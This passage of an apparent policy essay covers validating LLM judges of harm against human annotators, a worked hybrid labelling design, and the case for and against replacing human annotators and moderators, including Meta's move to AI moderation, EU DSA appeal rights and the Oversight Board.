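The prototype evaluates factual answers, and Dietz does not report testing whether it reduces the influence of suggestions. It could work well for detecting some harms. For example, disabled users might highlight passages in which a chatbot congratulates someone for an ordinary errand, mark such praise as something to avoid, and have the judge look for it in 20,000 replies.

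But matching replies to nuggets can require judgement. Whether a sentence praises someone for an ordinary errand or a real achievement depends on what is ordinary for that person, and the automated judge may read this as an outsider would. A reply can also be demeaning in a way that no nugget covers. People therefore still need to give their overall reaction to a random sample of replies.

### Annotators who use language models

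A crowd worker who asks a chatbot for the answer brings the machine's suggestion into a project that never meant to show one. The effect on validation depends on how many do it. Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Suppose a judge agrees with honest annotators on 70% of comments and with copied chatbot answers on 95%. With 8% of the labels copied, the measured agreement is

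0.92 × 70% + 0.08 × 95% = 72%

With 84% copied, it is 91%, and a poor judge looks excellent.

More recent evidence suggests that projects can limit how often crowd workers submit a model's answers as their own. When Nakamura and colleagues recruited workers on CloudResearch Connect in 2026, they disabled copying and pasting and used several checks for bots and careless work. The workers agreed with the trained coders less than the models did, which suggests that most weren't submitting a good model's answers, though some may have been.

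A project can also include a few items on which popular chatbots are known to give an unusual answer. An annotator who repeatedly gives the same unusual answers deserves a follow-up question but not automatic removal, since some annotators may sincerely hold those views.

### Monitoring at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, whose AI tools are used by millions of teachers, routes output flagged by LLM judges to human analysts. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges that each check the tools' output for one kind of failure, such as flattery, factual errors or discriminatory framing. Analysts read what the judges flag and decide whether to change a product. A separate system moderates conversations as they happen.

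The analysts were wasting time on false alarms. In six months the judges had reported 140,000 failures, and a second LLM judge confirmed only 6% of them. To reduce false alarms, the team chose the best model for each judge and softened many of the instructions, for example by telling a judge to pass anything that was a matter of opinion. It also ran many of the judges up to five times on each item and raised an alert only if every run found a failure.

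The team measured the effect on 2,482 synthetic test cases. Before the changes, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. Afterwards they raised 88, of which 43 were correct, a precision of 49%. An analyst now reads about two flags to find a real failure, down from about 167. To check that the judges had not become too lenient, the team assembled 570 synthetic cases of egregious failure, and the new judges caught all of them. Before the changes, the weakest judge had caught 73% of its cases.

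This is a good result for a team with few analysts, but it provides almost no evidence about subtle harms. Rohlfs and colleagues excluded borderline cases from the egregious set, and they acknowledge that synthetic cases may under-represent contested or culturally specific failures. They didn't compare errors between demographic groups. They also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases they used to measure the improvement.

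Requiring every run to flag a failure also makes subtle harms easier to miss. Suppose a judge flags a mildly demeaning reply in 60% of its runs. If the runs are independent, three runs will all flag it only 22% of the time (0.6³), and five runs only 8%. Runs of the same model are rarely independent, so the real loss would be smaller. The judge for bias and discrimination, which uses a single run, flagged none of the 2,482 cases after the changes. Either the cases contained no such failures or the judge missed them, and telling which would require human labels on a random sample of the cases it passed.

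MagicSchool records cases where the runs disagree but doesn't add them to the analysts' main queue. Those cases and a random sample of the ones every run passed would be the obvious place to start looking for subtle harms.

### When to validate again

A validation result applies to one judge, one prompt, one population and one kind of content. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues criticise the common assumption that a judge validated in one study is ready for use in another. A project should repeat the check when any of the following changes.

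When a vendor upgraded one of MagicSchool's judge models, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not become worse. Companies can update or withdraw a model without notice, so projects should record the exact version and watch for sudden changes in scores.

**The guidelines or prompt.** Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to their prompts, which improved four systems and made two others worse. One of the four, ShieldGemma, raised its F1 score from 0.45 to 0.64 by becoming more lenient towards both reclaimed and hateful posts. A project that rechecked only the reclaimed posts would have missed the greater leniency towards hateful ones. Smaller details may matter too. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) describes an experiment with 12 versions of one hate speech task, varying details such as whether the model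 is given tweets singly or in batches of six. A project could run a smaller version of this experiment before choosing a prompt.

Ochieng and colleagues' judges agreed well with Luo annotators but hardly at all with AmaXhosa annotators, so a product that gains users in a new country or community needs new human labels.

Slang and social norms change. For example, a community may reclaim a word, or an ordinary phrase may become a coded insult. The judge's labels can stay the same while the right answer changes, so monitoring the judge alone will not reveal the change. The project has to collect new human labels at regular intervals.

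If agreement between the judge and people falls, a stored set of labelled replies helps to find the cause.

| What to repeat | What a change suggests |
|---|---|
| The current judge labels the stored replies again | The model or the prompt has changed |
| New members of the same group label the stored replies | The group's judgement has changed, or the new annotators differ from the old ones |
| The judge and people both label new replies | The content has changed, if the first two checks show no change |

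### What to report

*LLJ Cards* consists of 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context of the evaluation, its criteria, the versions the team tried, the final setup, and the checks on the result. For a judge of harm, the most useful questions cover the model's version and date of use, the full prompt, how the team turned the output into a score, which other models and prompts it tested, and whether it reports results by group. They also cover the team's background, what could go wrong if the results are misleading, and who will maintain or retire the judge.

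The cards include a question about how often a team should re-evaluate its judge, but leave the answer to the team. They don't directly include a question about whether annotators had seen the judge's labels. A hybrid evaluation should report this, along with how many items each routing rule selected, who labelled them, and how often people overruled the judge on the random sample. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether human reviewers judged the items independently or just approved the judge's labels.

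### A complete hybrid design

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about health and public services. It wants to know what share of a month's 20,000 replies break its written safety rules, and what share disabled users and other users would find demeaning. The two questions need separate labels, because a reply can follow every rule and still be demeaning.

| Stage | Replies | Who labels them | Human labels |
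|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 100, half random and half difficult | 5 disabled users and 5 other users per reply | 1,000 |
| Machine labelling | All 20,000 | Two LLM judges from different companies | 0 |
| Random sample, "demeaning" | 600 | 1 disabled user and 1 other user per reply | 1,200 |
| Extra labels to measure disagreement | 150 of the same 600 | 4 more people from each group per reply | 1,200 |
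| Random sample, "breaks a rule" | The same 600 | 2 trained reviewers per reply | 1,200 |
| Known weak category | 400 replies to users who mention a disability | 3 disabled users per reply | 1,200 |
| Disagreement between judges | 200 | 3 disabled users per reply | 600 |
| Total | 1,300 replies that people read | | 6,400 |

In the pilot, annotators highlight what they find demeaning before they see any machine label. The company turns their notes into criteria for the judges, chooses the main judge and finalizes the prompt. It uses the second judge only to find disagreements. Trained reviewers are the right people to apply the written rules, with a clinician for medical questions. Whoever owns the rules settles the cases where they disagree.

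In every later stage, people label replies without seeing the judges' answers, and they see replies from the different routes in mixed order. If nobody labels more than 50 replies, the company needs at least 70 disabled annotators and 34 others. At two minutes per label, the median time for a DICES conversation, the work takes about 213 hours. Having the same four people label every reply once would require 80,000 labels, more than 12 times as many.

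The published rates come only from the random sample, after a statistical correction that uses the main judge's 20,000 labels. If the judge does as well as the one in the earlier worked example, and the rates are 30% for disabled users and 18% for others, the standard errors will be about 1.6 and 1.2 percentage points. The 600 replies chosen by category or disagreement serve only to correct individual labels and to find what the criteria have missed.

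The 150 replies with five labels from each group show how much members of each group disagree with one another and allow a replacement test within each group. Any leftover money should go toward extra labels for replies where a group's first five labels differed.

The company should decide in advance what it will do if the judge fails. If the judge fails only on replies to users who mention a disability, disabled annotators keep labelling that category and the judge handles the others. If the judge fails among disabled users generally, the company can still publish their corrected rate, but it shouldn't use the judge to decide which individual replies are demeaning.

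The company stores all 1,300 replies and reruns them whenever the model or prompt changes. Every three months, one person from each group labels each of 200 new random replies. With the error rates from the earlier example, this would detect a change of about 5 percentage points in the judge's average error. A harm that occurs in one reply in 1,000 has a 55% chance of being absent from the random 600, so the company also needs a way for users to report replies, and people to read the reports.

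## Participation, accountability and the right to decide

The company with the health chatbot pays disabled users to label its replies, but it alone decides how demeaning a reply must be before it acts. If a future automated judge predicted those users' labels perfectly, the company could stop paying them and its published rates would be just as accurate. Many people would still object that those who have to live with a standard of harm should help set and apply it, and that predicting their views correctly doesn't give them that role.

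Improving the models cannot resolve the objection that automated judges deny people participation in these decisions. A perfect opinion poll would not make elections unnecessary, because an election also gives voters the power to remove a government. But annotators gain very little power of that kind by labelling comments, so the value of participation may not be a reason to keep human annotators.

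### What replacement takes away

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals for using generative AI in place of human participants, including Gilardi and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with crowd workers. Fourteen of the proposals mentioned speed, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned the diversity of the data, and six mentioned protecting participants from harm. Only one was critical of the idea overall.

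The review lists technical problems with the models of the time, such as "value lock-in", where a model keeps giving the answers of the period it was trained in after opinion has changed. Agnew and colleagues accept that technical progress may overcome such problems. Their deeper objection concerns what they call representation, which means finding out what a group needs, acting on it and responding when it changes, and inclusion, which means that the group's members hold some power themselves. This follows the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein, who saw participation as redistributing power to people excluded from political and economic processes.

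People who supply data keep some of this power, because they can withhold the data, opt out, complain or resist. If the guidelines tell annotators to label every compliment about disability "harmless", a disabled annotator can refuse, argue with the researcher or tell a journalist. An LLM judge given the same guidelines will normally return the label. According to Agnew and colleagues, replacing the annotator gives some of these powers to the developers, while others disappear.

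They also argue that replacement damages understanding, because a researcher interprets a rating partly by imagining being in the participant's place. If an alien in the laboratory nudged the mouse and the computer recorded a 2 on a preference scale, the researcher would have no reason to think that the alien preferred anything. This is a good argument against studying human minds through a model's answers. It is weaker for labelling, where a project can compare the judge's labels with people's and doesn't need to suppose that the judge feels anything.

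### What paid annotation gives people

People who ask to take part in a decision may want others to speak for them only with their consent, someone to be accountable for the decision, or the power to change it. Defenders of human annotation often treat these demands as one, although annotation meets some of them much better than others.

Having members of a group label data helps most with representation. Labels from a representative sample show what the group thinks, and new labels show when its opinion changes. But annotators can consent only for themselves. Twenty blind people who agree to label jokes about blindness have no mandate from other blind people to settle which jokes are acceptable. And if the labels matter only as information about the group's opinion, an automated judge that is accurate enough could supply most of that information, so the argument for human annotators based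 on representation depends on how accurate the judge is.

Accountability requires someone who can explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Annotators are poorly suited to this because they are usually anonymous and may not know what their labels are for. The company is responsible whether a label came from human annotators or a model. Human labels help indirectly because outsiders can check the automated judge against them, but only if the company shares them.

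Annotation is least useful to people who want to change a norm. Under prescriptive guidelines, an annotator who disagrees with the rule and labels accordingly is treated as having made a mistake. Descriptive annotation records the disagreement, but the researcher still chooses the question, the cutoff and how to use the result. On the town forum, the comment about the group home stays up even if most disabled residents label it hateful, because it doesn't break the rules. To get it removed, the residents would have to change the rules, which they can't do by labeling comments.

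### Unelected and token annotators

A company shouldn't present crowd labels as a community's decision, even if the workers are a representative sample. Crowd workers are unelected, and the people who sign up for a labelling website are not a random sample of any community. Jurors are unelected too, but courts draw them by lot and people accept their verdicts. Jurors also hear evidence from both sides, discuss it, and reach a verdict that the court generally has to respect, whereas crowd workers label alone, and the researcher can outvote them or discard their answers.

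Including people as annotators can also be tokenism. Suppose a company adds five disabled people to a panel of 95 others, takes the majority label and announces that disabled people helped to set its standards. Even if the five always vote together, they can change the label only when between 46 and 50 of the others call a reply harmful. Agnew and colleagues note that being involved in a process is not the same as having a voice in it, and this applies to badly designed annotation as much as to simulated participants. One way to detect tokenism is to ask what the company would have done differently if the annotators had given the opposite answers.

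Dropping a token role doesn't give the people concerned any other say, though supporters of replacement may conclude, perhaps rightly, that the role itself is no loss. Some communities may prefer to leave the work to a machine, and Agnew and colleagues think an inclusive process would involve asking them.

Identifying who is affected is also harder than it looks. A rule about hateful comments affects the people they target, those who write them and those who read them. The participation argument supports giving each group a part in the decision, but not a veto.

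### Harm to the people who read the material

Human review can harm the people who do it, which the participation argument can easily overlook. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) considers human moderators vital for understanding context, but its *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* also describes their work as "often psychologically harmful". *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from APC, an association that campaigns on internet rights, describes an industry that has long relied on underpaid workers and "outsourced trauma". In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls that critics called Sama, Meta's longtime moderation contractor in Africa, a sweatshop because of how it treated its poorly paid staff.

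These accounts all describe real harm, but none measures how many reviewers suffer it or for how long. They also concern moderators, who may see violent material all day. Someone who labels fifty condescending remarks probably runs a much smaller risk. The harm is therefore a strong reason to automate the review of graphic material, but a weaker one to automate most of the labelling that people disagree about.

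Much of the worst material is also the easiest to judge. People from different groups will mostly agree that a video of a killing, posted to celebrate it, breaks a rule against glorifying violence. If an automated judge handles 20,000 such videos and people check a random 300, reviewers watch 98.5% fewer of them. A person still needs to judge exceptions, such as footage of a massacre that a witness posts as evidence.

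Hate speech is the difficult case because the people whose judgement a project most needs may also be those the material hurts most. Agnew and colleagues concede that the technical failings of models don't defeat the case for protecting participants, but they reply that participants should help decide which risks are worth taking. A company that spares a group from reading abuse about itself without consulting the group also removes its say over what counts as abuse. But annotators who need the money may accept work that harms them. A project can reduce that pressure by describing the material to annotators beforehand, limiting how much of it each one reads, and paying them for items they choose to skip.

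The choice between human and AI moderators has no clean solution. In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, Heer (2026) quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who says that people disapprove when moderation traumatises human reviewers, but complain about lost jobs and lost accountability when AI takes over. Heer adds that Meta made the problem worse by building platforms too large to moderate well.

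### Meta's move to automated moderation

In a 2025 quarterly report quoted by WYSU (2025), Meta wrote that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". In March 2026 the company announced that it would rely less on contractors such as Accenture, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported, and RTÉ quoted its plan to give AI work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content". By June, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had replaced half of all requests for human review. For some kinds of content, they were due to handle nine in ten tasks by the end of the year.

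Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes how the company divides work between AI and people. Meta promises to give AI the main role in enforcement only after the system has consistently beaten existing methods in all its tests. People write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Users can still appeal other decisions, but Meta doesn't promise that a person will decide those appeals. It consults outside experts and other interested parties on its policies, but doesn't give users or affected groups a vote on them.

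The successes Meta reports by policy area concern stolen log-in details, sexual solicitation and impersonation. These are mostly questions of fact, so good results on them are weak evidence that its systems can judge reclaimed slurs. Meta also says its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations, but an average can improve while one group fares worse. If human reviewers made 900 mistakes on posts in common languages and 100 on posts in a rare one, and the AI made 700 and 170, the AI would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 70% more in the rare language.

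*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) summarises what Meta employees told the Guardian. They said that automated tools misread nuance, especially outside English, and that users have few ways to appeal. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. These counts include only takedowns the group heard about, and they don't show how many were mistakes or how many AI caused. The new systems also arrived only in March.

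The employees' complaints about appeals matter most for accountability. According to Harrison Dupré, one employee told the Guardian that even people who know somebody at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, found that users could often appeal a mistaken ban only through more AI. Meta's promise that people make the final decision could still be true if few users get that far.

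If human reviewers decide fewer appeals, Meta's moderation models could eventually get worse too. According to heise online, Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. With fewer new decisions, the company will have fewer examples of how reviewers interpret new slang.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of this a legal duty. Under Article 20, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Art. 20 DSA*, an online platform must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after it removes or hides their post, suspends their account or stops them earning money from their posts. People who report a post as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up. A Black user can therefore complain if the platform deletes their friendly greeting as a slur, as can a disabled user if it rejects their report of illegal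 abuse.

Article 20(6) adds that platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not "solely on the basis of ...". The article still allows the first decision, before anyone complains, to be fully automated.

The article doesn't define supervision, so one platform might have a person read every complaint afresh while another has a person approve a model's recommendation. The second arrangement could add little, since the annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment mostly followed the suggestions they saw. The article also doesn't specify what staff must be qualified in. A reviewer may know the platform's policies thoroughly but not the dialect of the post.

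Complaints can correct how a rule is applied more easily than they can change the rule. The platform has to reverse a removal if the post was neither illegal nor against its terms, but Article 20 gives users no right to make it change terms they think are unfair. The article also covers only decisions about users' content and accounts, so it doesn't require a company that uses an automated judge to score its own chatbot's replies to let anyone challenge the scores.

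Under the act (Council of the EU, 2022), users can take a dispute to certified outside bodies that charge them little or nothing and normally decide within 90 days. Platforms must report how often they implemented these decisions, so the law evidently allows for cases where they don't. The act also gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", independent organisations with proven expertise in finding illegal content. An organisation run by an affected group could apply for this status, which would give it more influence over which posts the platform reviews, but not over what the platform's own rules prohibit.

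### The Oversight Board's call for comments

Meta's Oversight Board offers another way to challenge decisions. Meta funds the board, but it operates independently (Reuters, *Meta's oversight board seeks public comments on hate speech moderation*, 2024). *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (Oversight Board, 2026) describes the board as 20 experts from around the world whose decisions on individual content bind Meta. Meta must respond to the board's policy recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them.

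Meta's Oversight Board can overrule a label and question a norm. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, it found that a deepfake contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it up. In 2024 it asked the public whether Meta was right to protect migrants and refugees only from the most severe attacks. Its members are appointed experts, though, and people affected by a rule take part mainly by appealing or sending comments. Until recently they couldn't appeal account penalties to the Board. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025) reported plans for a pilot that would allow such appeals.

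On October 1, 2026, the Board invited comments on the use of language models in moderation. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists six subjects:

- how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers
- how to route content and escalate it to people
- how to use context without bias or invented facts
- how well models handle images, sound and languages with little training data
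- how to explain decisions to users and handle their appeals
- how to test and audit the systems

The call is not binding, and the guidance that follows will be advice to companies. Most of the listed subjects concern how to apply a standard well. The list leaves out who should write the rules and whether affected groups should have a formal role in testing the models, although people can raise other issues in their comments.

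One response, CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), comes from a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism. The nonprofit expects language models to free human teams for complex cases, but warns about coded language, such as a juice box emoji used to mean Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A written comment can draw attention to a harm the guidelines don't mention, which an annotator choosing between "hateful" and "not hateful" can't do. Smaller communities may have no organisation with enough staff to write one.

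In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, call for independent oversight whether people or AI moderate, and urge Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. They are right that having human reviewers doesn't by itself make a company accountable. But the Board's research draws partly on confidential access to Meta's system, and outsiders can't check evidence that remains confidential.

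### Panels, deliberation and appeals

A panel of affected people can have the power that annotators lack. Suppose the town forum draws 12 disabled residents and 12 others by lot from people willing to serve, and pays them for two days. Each member first labels 40 past comments alone. The panel then discusses the comments its members labeled differently, hears from somebody whose comment the forum removed, and votes on changes to the rule. The forum's operator has agreed to adopt the result or publish its reasons for refusing.

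If this panel banned calls for segregation, the comment about the group home would be removed, and an LLM judge could apply the new rule to thousands of other comments. The residents would have helped set the standard even though they labelled only a few comments themselves.

A panel can also make decisions when its members share no judgement that an automated judge could predict. Members of the communities that reclaimed the n-word and the f-word barely agreed on which posts were hateful. They could still vote for a policy, such as leaving such posts up unless a community member reports them. Those who lose the vote may accept the policy because the procedure was fair, but they have no such reason to accept a label that contradicts their judgement.

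Deliberation has its own faults. Confident speakers may dominate, 12 people can't reflect every disabled resident's experience, and an operator that chooses the cases can steer the outcome. A majority might also vote to silence people it dislikes. ECNL (2025) treats international human rights as a common baseline for companies, regulators and civil society. The forum could use those rights to limit what its panel may decide.

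Appeals can then show where the rule or the judge is failing. If human reviewers reverse 30% of appealed removals for disabled users but only 10% for other users, the operator should look for the cause and bring the disputed cases back to the panel. Appeal figures exclude users who gave up or never knew they could appeal, so the operator still needs random audits.
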